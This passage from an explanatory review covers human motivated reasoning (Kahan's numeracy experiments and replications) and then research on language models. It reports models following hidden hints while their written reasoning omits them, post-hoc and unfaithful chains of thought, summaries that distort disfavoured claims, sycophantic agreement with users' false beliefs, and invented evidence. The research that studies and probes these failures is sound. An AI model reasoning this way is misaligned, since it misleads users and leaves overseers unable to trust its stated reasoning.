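Skilled people may do both, but each claim needs its own evidence. Selective checking could produce Kahan's result on the handgun table, but it can't easily explain why the largest replication found the same size of bias at every level of numeracy. Older research suggests that intelligent and politically knowledgeable people think of more reasons for their own side, but it provides less evidence on whether those reasons are more convincing.

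Suppose a woman calculates that she owes $4,000 in tax, goes through the figures again and finds a mistake. If her first total had been a $4,000 refund, she would have filed without rechecking. She is checking selectively, because she accepts a quick answer that pleases her and works through one that threatens her. Her brother has already decided that his boat is a business expense, and he reads the tax rules until he finds one he can stretch to cover it. He is arguing for a fixed conclusion, and the more he knows about tax law, the better his case will be.

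Skill with numbers makes the sister more likely to find real mistakes, but only ones that cost her money. Knowledge of tax law makes the brother more persuasive whether or not he is right.

Other research supports selective checking. *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (Khanna and Sood, 2017) reviews studies in which people searched less thoroughly for evidence about claims they liked and put more effort into claims they disliked. In some of these studies, wanting a different answer helped people notice the cell of a two-by-two table that they usually neglect. Khanna and Sood also mention a simpler possibility, that people in a hurry misread a row or column heading in the way they expect.

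### Motivation to reason without motivated reasoning

Kahan and colleagues explain their result by selective checking, in which numerate people recalculate only when their first impression of the handgun table is unwelcome. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre ask where motivated reasoning occurs in this process.

Motivated reasoning, as Kahan defines it, skews the weight a person gives to evidence. But a numerate liberal who recalculates because a handgun ban seems to have failed does the same sums she would do for a skin cream and gets the right answer. A liberal who stops because the ban seems to have worked hasn't calculated, so she has no result to underweight. Motivation affects whether people reason, but it doesn't distort the reasoning they do. If so, even a firmly established motivated numeracy effect would not be evidence for identity-protective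 cognition. It would still count against the science comprehension thesis, which predicts a shrinking gap.

They also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people often check the skin-cream table, which threatens nobody's identity, so the lack of a threat can't fully explain why they leave a pleasing handgun table unchecked. The philosopher Neil Levy took Kahan to mean that capable people recognize a threatening answer and hold back their reasoning. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that nobody could recognize the threat without first doing the calculation. They guess that people avoid calculating on political topics because they don't want to risk finding bad news. Less numerate people presumably feel the same reluctance, and avoiding a calculation takes no skill.

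Later data suggest that numerate people don't always use their skill. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants either the skin-cream problem or a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. In their first experiment, highly numerate people were right 88.5% of the time on the skin cream and 68.3% on the prayer rooms. Less numerate people did about equally badly on both (40.8% and 47.0%). A second experiment had the same pattern, with a smaller drop for numerate people, from 85.4% to 75.4%.

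One could object that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre define motivated reasoning too narrowly. The woman who rechecks only the totals she dislikes does honest arithmetic each time, but over the years she will pay too little tax. Many people would call that motivated reasoning, and Kunda probably would too, since on her account a wish can work by making the search for reasons one-sided. Kahan also has a looser definition, on which people "unconsciously conform assessment of factual information to some goal" other than the truth, and selective checking fits it fairly well. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre discuss a related philosophical view, that a person can be irrational for ignoring evidence she could easily have obtained, but they don't settle whether it applies here.

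Their point about the experiment doesn't depend on the definition. They claim only that the experiment hasn't ruled out selective checking, not that it happened. They also suggest that numerate people may be better informed, and so have stronger reasons to doubt a source that contradicts them. Either way, numerate people could disagree more with each other without being better at deceiving themselves.

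### A model with invented numbers

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the quick answer is always wrong, as it is with Kahan's tables. People check it with probability 0.8 if it threatens them and 0.4 if it pleases them. Checking leads to the right answer with probability 0.3 for low-skill people and 0.9 for high-skill people. Anyone who doesn't check, or checks without success, keeps the quick answer. The chance of being right is the chance of checking multiplied by the chance that checking succeeds.

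| Quick answer | Correct answer | Chance of checking | Right, low skill | Right, high skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening | Congenial | 0.8 | 24% | 72% |
| Pleasing | Uncongenial | 0.4 | 12% | 36% |
| Congeniality bias | | | 12 points | 36 points |

The bias triples, although skilled and unskilled people check equally often in each situation. Skilled people are more accurate in both rows. A researcher who saw only the growing gap might conclude that skill makes people more partisan, when here it only makes their checking more effective.

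The tripling depends on assuming that people who check and fail return to the quick answer. If they toss a coin instead, the bias grows only from 26 points to 38. Under either assumption, skill helps half as much on uncongenial tables as on congenial ones, because people check uncongenial tables half as often.

Researchers can therefore use this ratio to estimate how selectively people check. In Kahan's data, high numeracy added about 26.5 points on congenial tables and 7 on uncongenial ones. If the model were right, people would check pleasing answers about a quarter as often as threatening ones, though the margins of error on those gains are wide. In Stagnaro and colleagues' data, the two gains were 11.1 and 11.0 points, which implies no selective checking, yet their participants showed a bias of 9.3 points.

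Something else probably caused that bias, perhaps a few people at every skill level who gave their side's answer without using the table. Selective checking could also produce a constant gap if skilled people were less selective by just the right amount, but that would be a coincidence.

### Deadlines and payments

Researchers have also tried to change how much people check, much as Bago and colleagues varied thinking time. If a deadline halved both checking rates in the model, the bias would also halve.

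A Swedish team gave 1,211 participants problems with tables about refugees and crime, or gender quotas and company performance, and limited some participants to 45 seconds per problem. The median time per problem was 32 seconds with the limit and 56 without it, and people under time pressure answered the political problems less accurately. The gap between the political camps narrowed slightly, as selective checking would predict, but too little to distinguish from chance. Half a minute may be enough for a numerate person to compare two proportions roughly, so the deadline was not a severe test.

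Numeracy itself reduced the bias on refugees and increased it on quotas. The team used only one version of each table, so it could compare different groups of people but not the same group's answers when the result was reversed.

Payment should work the other way, by giving people a reason to check answers they like. In May 2021, Chung and colleagues showed 3,050 Americans a table about mask mandates and COVID-19 cases, after promising about two thirds of them $1 for a correct answer. The money didn't affect accuracy, and only about 42% of people answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. A dollar may have been too little, and people who trusted their first impression had no reason to think checking would earn them anything.

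The bias did seem to grow with numeracy, whether or not people were paid. The figures below are estimates from a statistical model.

| Group | Bias, people who solved about 1 of 6 numeracy problems | Bias, people who solved about 4 of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 4 points | 15 points |
| $1 for a correct answer | −1 point | 9 points |

The growth was clearer in the larger, paid group (*p* = 0.023) than in the unpaid group (*p* = 0.073). Stagnaro and colleagues count this study as a failed replication, which seems a little harsh, since the estimated growth is in the same direction as Kahan's and about half the size. But the study isn't firm evidence for Kahan either. When participants took the numeracy test before seeing the table, the congeniality bias disappeared.

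The detailed results don't fit selective checking well. If numerate people checked selectively, they should do better than less numerate people on both kinds of table. But among unpaid participants, they did worse on uncongenial data (34% against 41%) and only slightly better on congenial data (49% against 45%). Perhaps people with middling skill confidently apply a shortcut while people with little skill guess, and guessing gives better results on these tables.

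Khanna and Sood showed people Kahan's handgun table, removed it, and only then offered some of them 10 cents for the correct answer. The offer came too late to affect how carefully anyone read the table, so it could only change what people reported. Their first two studies had a total of 1,290 people, all of whom had passed a numeracy test, and the results differed by side.

| Participants | Bias without payment | Bias with 10 cents |
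|---|---|---|
| Supporters of carrying concealed guns | 12.0 points | 13.9 points |
| Opponents of carrying concealed guns | 14.4 points | −3.9 points |

The bias disappeared among opponents because more of them gave the correct answer when it was uncongenial, though the evidence for this change is borderline (*p* = 0.05). Some had probably worked out the answer before but not wanted to report it, while others may have guessed more evenhandedly once money was involved. In a third study with a broader sample, correct answers on uncongenial data also rose among opponents, from 25.6% to 32.5%, but not among supporters. Some of one side's apparent bias in interpreting data may therefore be a reluctance to report the uncongenial answer, but Khanna and Sood could only speculate about why the sides differed.

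Payment seems to help more when people don't need to calculate. Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, paid Americans for correctly judging whether political headlines were true. In four experiments with 3,364 people in total, payment reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mostly because people became more willing to believe true news that favoured the other party. Judging a headline depends mostly on what people know and are willing to admit, but a small payment won't teach someone how to compare two proportions.

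### Making the table easier

In the model, teaching people to calculate would widen the gap rather than reduce the bias, because people would still check threatening answers more often and their checks would be more likely to succeed. A better remedy would make the correct answer visible at a glance, so that people who stop early still get it right.

The two British experiments are a fair test of this idea. Gustafsson and colleagues showed each participant the same table twice, with help the second time. In the first experiment, the help was a text that worked through the calculation and gave the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63%, but the bias shrank only slightly. The researchers suspect many people didn't read the text closely. In the second, they printed the percentages in the table itself, and overall accuracy rose from 51% to 72%.

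The table below shows the second experiment's results for the prayer-room problem. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures support for strict authority and traditional values. They expected high scorers to welcome evidence that more generous rules for prayer rooms had increased support for extremism, and low scorers to welcome the opposite.

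| Participants | Correct answer | Right at first | Right with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers | Congenial | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| High scorers | Uncongenial | 31.1% | 62.2% |
| Low scorers | Congenial | 65.8% | 86.8% |
| Low scorers | Uncongenial | 46.9% | 73.5% |

The bias fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers, entirely because more of them accepted the unwelcome answer, but only from 19 points to 13 among low scorers. The comparison includes only 171 people, and because no group saw the plain table twice, some of the improvement may come from having a second look. Even so, people evidently did not stick to an answer once the table clearly contradicted it, as someone determined to defend a conclusion might have.

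Simpler problems reduced the bias less in other studies. In the earlier experiment on Mechanical Turk, easier numbers left most of it in place. Khanna and Sood put percentages in a table about raising the minimum wage, but opponents of a rise still read it correctly 89.3% of the time when they liked the answer and 62.0% of the time when they didn't. Supporters showed the reverse of the usual bias, with 87.0% correct when they disliked the answer and 76.2% when they liked it. Because the table was so easy, opponents' mistakes seem to reflect disbelief or loyalty more than unfinished arithmetic.

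Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, replaced the table with two lines of equal length, one for each group of cities or patients. They coloured each line to show the proportions that got better and worse, so people could compare them by eye. Among 1,000 American workers on Mechanical Turk, 56% read the lines correctly, compared with 43% for the table. The lines helped as much with the skin cream problem as with the handgun problem, so they seem to have made the problems easier without specifically reducing political bias.

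Yu and Opfer found no clear sign that numeracy strengthened the effect of party. But in an unplanned analysis, numerate people were more influenced by what they had expected the data to show, for both the skin cream and gun control. Since no party has a position on a made-up skin cream, this suggests that people check answers that surprise them, not only answers that threaten their group, as Tappin and his co-authors had argued from other experiments. However, politics was only weakly related to opinions about gun control in this sample (r = 0.24), so party was a poor guide to which answer a person would welcome.

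### Do skilled people produce more reasons for their side?

Kahan sometimes describes skilled people as using their reasoning to make information support their identity, which is closer to arguing for a fixed conclusion than to selective checking. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that this is the common picture of how skill makes bias worse. In this picture, skilled people find more faults in arguments against their side and more arguments in its favour. A task with two possible answers can't show whether this happens.

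In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments in which people judged arguments about affirmative action and gun control. Participants rated arguments that matched their own attitude as stronger. They also tended to argue against opposing arguments while accepting ones they agreed with without much criticism, which psychologists call disconfirmation bias. Taber and Lodge expected politically knowledgeable people to be more biased because they know more facts to use against an unwelcome argument, and the results supported this.

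They measured political knowledge, which isn't the same as numeracy or reasoning skill. A person who knows a great deal about gun control can raise more objections to a bad argument simply because she knows more of what is wrong with it. If she also knows less about the weaknesses of her own side's case, perhaps because of what she reads, she will look biased even if she didn't decide on the conclusion first. So the result fits both rationalization and the explanation from prior beliefs.

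The psychologist David Perkins and his colleagues asked people of different ages and levels of education to think about a public question, such as whether more money for schools would improve teaching. People gave their first opinion, then listed the reasons they could think of on either side. Most listed far more reasons for their own opinion than against it. People with higher IQs listed more reasons for their own side, but no more for the other side.

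This is the most direct evidence that ability contributes to one-sided argument. It doesn't show that people formed their opinions on other grounds, since an intelligent person may have formed her opinion because of the reasons she lists. A longer list also isn't necessarily more persuasive. But Perkins also found that people could think of many more opposing reasons when pressed, which suggests that they had the ability and didn't use it.

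Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge what others tell them, not to work out the truth alone. If that is right, people should look mostly for reasons that support their own side, and skilled arguers should be especially good at finding them. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. They point to the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle that only about one person in ten solves alone but most groups solve after discussion.

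Their theory is hard to test directly because it concerns how reasoning evolved, and the group results have other possible explanations, such as one member knowing the answer and convincing the rest. The theory still suggests that one-sided reasoning does less damage when someone with a different view can object, and the people in the table experiments all worked alone.

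## Do language models reason toward a favoured conclusion?

Language models sometimes do this, in the limited sense that something other than the evidence determines the answer and the written reasoning then supports it. A hint in the prompt, training, or an answer the model already leans towards can have this effect. But when researchers reran four experiments on political motivated reasoning with models in place of people, the models did not follow the human pattern.

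Models are easier to study than people in some ways. Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint, and it keeps no memory of earlier attempts. They can also record the numbers it computes as it answers.

### What could play the part of a motive

A language model produces text in small pieces and calculates each piece from all the text before it. The reasoning it writes before its final answer, called its chain of thought, can therefore change that answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that the reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first. Similarly, a student who has already looked up the solution can still write out the working above it.

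Kunda's motives are wishes, but researchers can study whether models reason toward a favoured conclusion without deciding whether models have wishes. They only need something that pushes a model towards one conclusion whatever the evidence. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to put his savings into his brother's restaurant, and adds that he is sure it will succeed. If training has rewarded answers that users like, the chatbot may write at length about the restaurant's good location and leave out how often restaurants fail. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two possible sources of such a push in 13 models by varying the identity and opinion a user discloses.

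Machine-learning researchers often use "motivated reasoning" for what is, strictly, rationalization. They also ask whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Reasoning can be motivated even when the chain of thought is faithful. Howe and Carroll (2025) note in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that an accurate record of one-sided reasoning could still mislead a reader.

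### Four human experiments with models as participants

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four political experiments published between 2013 and 2016. They did not assign the models personas, such as a 50-year-old Republican. Earlier work had found that assigning personas changes how models reason.

In one of the original experiments, people read about a 2007 US energy law. Some learned they would later have to justify their choice of party, which was meant to make them think as partisans. Others learned they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to make them careful. Expecting to justify their party choice moved people towards their party's position, while expecting to justify their opinion of the law made no difference. The other three experiments used politicized claims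 about science, descriptions of how divided the parties were, and statements about how much a policy would affect the reader.

The researchers averaged each model's answers in every condition and compared them with the human averages using Kendall's tau, a correlation. It checks, for every pair of conditions, whether the people and the model put them in the same order. A value of 1 means they always do, 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and −1 means they never do. Where the original studies split their results by party, the researchers compared the models with Democrats, because most models lean left.

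| Topic of the human experiment | Models with enough answers | Range of correlations | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy law | 7 | −0.03 to 0.53 | 2 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | 4 | −0.02 to 0.50 | 0 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act (immigration) | 4 | −0.26 to 0.31 | 1 |
| Tax cuts and education | 7 | −0.02 to 0.22 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini has the highest value, 0.53. Ignoring ties, this means that the model and the people ordered about three quarters of the pairs of conditions the same way, compared with the half expected by chance.

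The table covers only 22 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment. In the other 18, the model left too many questions unanswered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all four experiments. Asking five of the models to give their reasons before answering solved most of this problem, but the correlations were no better, ranging from −0.41 to 0.38. The researchers also reran the fracking experiment with personas that matched the original participants' age, party, income and other traits, and no correlation reached 0.24.

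These results are decent evidence that such models can't stand in for people in experiments like these. They are weaker evidence about whether models reason towards favoured conclusions, because a model could do so without resembling people. A model has no party, so telling it to justify its choice of party gives it nothing to defend. Most of the ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest, Mistral Small 4, is small. None of the four experiments used a contingency table, so the study doesn't test motivated numeracy.

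### The same data under different labels

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) is the nearest equivalent of the handgun experiment. Yang gave four recent models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) invented datasets to analyse. The models worked as agents, able to write and run code and choose their own methods. As with the skin cream and the handgun ban, Yang changed only the labels, not the numbers.

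In the medical task, an agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to say whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The exposure was labelled alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. Yang built in a real harmful effect. An agent that adjusted for patients' age and earlier illnesses would find it, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. An agent that also adjusted for clinic visits and medication *after* the exposure would find a weaker effect or none. Both choices might look reasonable to someone in a hurry, so a preference could influence the analysis.

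Yang had already measured the models' prior beliefs by repeatedly asking them which of two claims was more likely, for instance that alcohol or that vaccination causes throat cancer. Two other tasks, about election fraud and the chances of a military attack, worked the same way. Across 1,800 runs, the agents concluded "yes" most often when the label matched a claim they already rated as likely, less often when the label was neutral, and least often when it matched a claim they rated as unlikely. This pattern held in all three subjects.

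An agent that does this may be reasoning well. Alcohol does cause throat cancer, and an epidemiologist would be right to consider that when reading ambiguous data on alcohol. The agents had to say whether the exposure causes cancer, whereas Kahan's participants only had to say what a table showed. Yang accepts that using prior beliefs is not always a defect, but points out that people often commission an analysis to learn what one dataset shows, and don't know what the agent believed beforehand.

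Yang therefore also looked at how the agents worked. Some ran more analyses, or chose different ones, depending on the label. He calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, clearest in the medical task. When he gave the agents less freedom in that task, the differences shrank but did not disappear. By "motivated reasoning" he means a selective search that protects a prior belief, which Kahan would call confirmation bias. So the study doesn't show anything like loyalty to a group, even though Yang could measure the agents' beliefs 162 times per subject.

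### When training supplies the conclusion

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarize documents, a task in which a model's own opinion should not matter. They used 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models hold to be true in one and contradicted it in the other. A good summary reports either claim as written.

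Every model reported claims it agreed with more faithfully than claims it disagreed with, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and the gap tended to be wider in larger models. On contested moral and political questions, where a model had no firm belief, there was almost no gap.

The researchers traced much of the problem to training. Tulu 3, a model whose developers released its intermediate versions, had a gap of 4.2 points after learning from example answers and 31.2 points after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the researchers' own training run, which left out safety examples, preference training added 11.5 points to a gap of 8.7, so its effect may vary a lot. They suggest that the people or programs marking the pairs tend to reject faithful summaries of false or offensive claims.

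When the models reasoned before summarizing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued in 65.1% of its chains of thought that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. GPT-4o more often changed the claim after reasoning only about structure and style, without mentioning whether the claim was true. Readers can at least see Claude's objection, and many people would want a model to object to false medical advice, but GPT-4o's readers get no sign that the summary differs from the source. Another language model classified the chains, so the percentages depend on its judgment.

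Howe and Carroll created such a conflict on purpose. They trained a small model to prefer one kind of answer, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model's reasoning increasingly distorted the principles to fit the preference it had learned.

### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model can follow a misleading cue in its prompt and write an explanation that doesn't mention the cue. A reader who sees only the explanation can't tell whether the cue affected the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked inside the model for evidence of whether it did.

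The researchers asked three small open models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, algebra, school science and common sense, each with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a label hidden in the question's formatting, or an answer already filled in as if the model had given it. They sorted the results by comparing each model's two answers to the same question.

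| Answer without the hint | Hint points to | Answer with the hint | Name for the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| B | B | B | Aligned |

Motivated and aligned cases look the same to anyone who sees only the hinted version, because both end in B. The researchers also excluded chains of thought that openly mentioned the expert or the hidden label, so there were few clues in the remaining text about which kind of case it was.

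They then trained probes, which are simple programs that learn to predict something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). One kind of probe used the activations from before the model had written any reasoning to predict whether the case would turn out to be motivated. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, was between 65% and 82%, where guessing would give 50%. A probe at this early point distinguished motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the entire chain of thought. A probe at the end of the chain did better.

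Another probe predicted which answer the hint had pointed to. At the end of the reasoning, it was right more than 86% of the time for Qwen and Gemma, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. In one example, its accuracy for Qwen was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the level of guessing halfway through, and was back at 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. That may be so, but the probe could identify the hinted answer even when the model didn't follow the hint, so its accuracy doesn't show that the hint determined the model's answer.

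Some behaviour called "motivated" is sensible. If a model is torn between A and B and reads that an expert chose B, it should probably choose B. The fault is in writing an argument for B that doesn't mention the expert. The filled-in answer, which changed the most answers, came with a request to explain the reasoning, which was more or less a request for a rationalization.

The models rarely switched to an answer other than the hinted one, so the switches were probably not mostly random. But the probes might be detecting something simpler than a plan to follow the hint. A model that is unsure of its answer is probably easier to sway, so a probe that detected only uncertainty could do fairly well. The researchers say they don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour.

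### Answers that come before the reasons

Models can also rationalize without a planted hint. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A consistent model should answer yes to one question and no to the other.

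In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly said no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly said no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second. In other cases, models gave different release dates for the same film in the two versions of a question.

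The researchers counted a pair as a contradiction only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of pairs and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on 0.04%, or two pairs, when it could think only briefly, and slightly more often when it could think at length. A model without the later training that teaches models to please users still contradicted itself on 3.25% of pairs, so that training can't be the whole explanation. The models favoured answering yes or no, rather than any particular view of rivers or films.

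The rewording might also have led the models to recall different facts, and so to reach different answers without any motivated reasoning. The researchers think this is less likely, partly because probes detected some of the lean in the models' activations before any reasoning began, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

Other researchers have tried to find out when a model settles on its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cuts the chain of thought short after each sentence and asks for the answer at that point. If the answer no longer changes, the remaining sentences probably came after the decision. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that ordinary chatbots and reasoning models often write such after-the-fact reasoning on common-sense and analytical problems. Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's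 output relied on the chain much more. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a simple probe could read a model's final answer from its activations before the chain began.

A model can settle on an answer before it reasons without being biased, just as a teacher who already knows that 17 × 6 is 102 can still write out a correct calculation. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports this. Models with strong beliefs about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak. Tests that look for early answers may therefore flag many cases in which the model simply knew the answer.

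### A theory in which identity steers the chain

Some researchers now base theories of human reasoning on how language models work. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a model continues a text. They imagine a person implicitly asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what someone like that does in that situation.

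In their notation, a person makes an observation *o* and then has a series of thoughts *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on. A network *p*, which stands for everything the person has absorbed from their culture, supplies each thought in light of all the earlier ones:

*z*ₖ ~ *p*( · | *o*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ₋₁)

The symbol ~ means that the thought is drawn from the possibilities that are likely under *p*. An early thought influences every later one. Quick thinking is a short chain, such as "10 cents" in answer to the bat-and-ball problem, and careful thinking is a longer one that works through the equations. No separate system corrects mistakes, so a longer chain helps only if its reasoning goes in the right direction.

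Leibo and his co-authors apply this to the handgun table with a chain of six steps. The imagined participant notes that his political identity depends on gun control working. He sees that crime fell in more of the cities with a ban, which suits him. He then compares the ratios, as he knows he should, and finds the opposite. He decides that he must have misread something, argues that the cities without a ban were probably different to begin with, and concludes that the ban worked. The paper distinguishes explicit norms, which a person can state as a rule, from implicit ones, which come from long habit. In this example, an implicit norm tied to the participant's identity overrides the explicit norm of comparing the ratios.

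The six steps are an illustration written for the paper, not a record of a person's or a model's reasoning, and the paper reports no experiment on the handgun table. The illustration also differs from Kahan's selective checking, because its participant calculates correctly and then explains away the result.

The evidence from people doesn't fit the theory especially well. Leibo and his co-authors cite Kahan's work for the claim that expertise can lead to worse decisions. But in the original experiment, numerate people did no worse than others on uncongenial handgun tables, and in the largest replication, numeracy helped people as much on uncongenial tables as on congenial ones. If skill mainly supplied better excuses, it should have helped less on the uncongenial tables. The imagined participant also rejects his calculation partly because of a prior belief, that gun control is well established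 to work. Someone with the same belief and no political identity could go through the same steps.

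## Do stronger models justify wrong conclusions more persuasively?

Larger models are somewhat better at changing people's minds when told to argue a case, and they seem to be nearly as persuasive when the case is false. But newer models are also misled less often by some kinds of prompt, so it's unclear whether stronger models leave more people believing false things. Researchers have mostly studied these two trends separately, and they have often found that a developer's choices and a user's instructions matter more than the model's capability.

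### Two rates and their product

A woman might ask a chatbot whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets, and mention that her neighbour is sure garlic works just as well. The chatbot misleads her only if it adopts the neighbour's view and she believes the reasons it gives. The misled rate is the share of such conversations in which the model reaches the wrong conclusion, and the acceptance rate is the share of those wrong answers that readers believe. Their product is the harm rate, the share of all such conversations that leave the reader believing something false.

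Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model sides with the neighbour 20% of the time (its misled rate) and readers accept 30% of those wrong answers (its acceptance rate). Its harm rate is 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%. A stronger model has a misled rate of 5% and an acceptance rate of 80%, so its harm rate is 4%. It does less harm even though its wrong answers are far more convincing. If its misled rate were 10%, its harm rate would be 8%, and at 7.5% the two models would be equally harmful.

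A lower misled rate can by itself raise the acceptance rate. A model that has stopped making obvious mistakes still makes subtle ones, and readers will miss a larger share of those even if the writing is no better. The harm rate also doesn't account for how much people use a model. If it halves but people ask three times as many questions, they are misled more often.

### How often models reach the wrong conclusion

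Models can be led to a conclusion and then argue for it, and early measurements suggested that this was common. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes 2025 research in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions, though they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. It also describes a study in which models agreed 63.7% of the time on average when users simply wrote that they believed a wrong answer.

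BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, allows a comparison across generations of models. Its 100 questions use real terms from fields such as medicine and law but make no sense. Three models grade each answer, which counts as clear pushback if it calls the question incoherent and declines to engage. The table gives the share of answers that were clear pushback, as published by Arena, a website that compares AI models.

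| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |

According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025, and Anthropic's were the first to do better. Progress has been uneven, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 48% and its successor only 37%. One of the three graders was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also had the highest score, so the results call for some caution. But a gap of more than 40 points between models of similar age is probably too large to be an artifact of the grading.

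Larger models generally do better on this test, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), pushed back only 13% of the time, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, did so 78% of the time. For most model families outside Anthropic's, more reasoning made the results worse. Arena suggests that these models use the extra reasoning to construct an answer rather than to check whether the question deserves one.

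Reasoning helps more when a question makes sense but assumes something false. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations, and tested six models on them with reasoning turned up and with it off or at a minimum. The table shows how often each model failed to reject a false claim. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the relative increase in the acceptance rate that would cancel the benefit of reasoning.

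| Model | Little or no reasoning | With reasoning | Rise in acceptance that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54.9% | 41.9% | 31% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 45.3% | 32.8% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 40.3% | 33.7% | 20% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.7% | 31.7% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 26.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 26.3% | 19% |

Every model did better with reasoning, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a rise in the acceptance rate from 50% to 53% would undo the gain. The researchers thought the answers written with reasoning were more confident and persuasive, but they didn't test this on readers. These answers were also less often neutral. The table counts a neutral answer to a false claim as a failure, although it does less harm than agreeing with the claim, so the real benefit of reasoning is probably smaller than it looks.

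The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. In 57%, the model's reasoning included doubts. In 43%, the reasoning showed the model leaving out contrary evidence, presenting only what helped the claim or misrepresenting facts. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always because the user had demanded an article or report. Much of this is rationalization in the ordinary sense, done largely at the user's request.

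*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) suggests why reasoning doesn't help more. The experiment added an unsupported premise to school-level mathematics problems, and models flagged it 8 to 30 percentage points less often when it made the question answerable than when it was no use. The models questioned a premise when they were stuck and mostly accepted it when it let them finish, which is a little like the selective checking that may explain the handgun experiment. Accepting the premise isn't necessarily a mistake, because it is cooperative in ordinary conversation to accept what the other person says, and nobody had told the models to check.

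The effect of reasoning is also mixed when the user states a wrong belief. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), reasoning made three models less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one. But when a model was initially uncertain, reasoning made it more likely to adopt the user's mistake. Whether reasoning made a switch from a correct answer to a wrong one less likely depended on the model.

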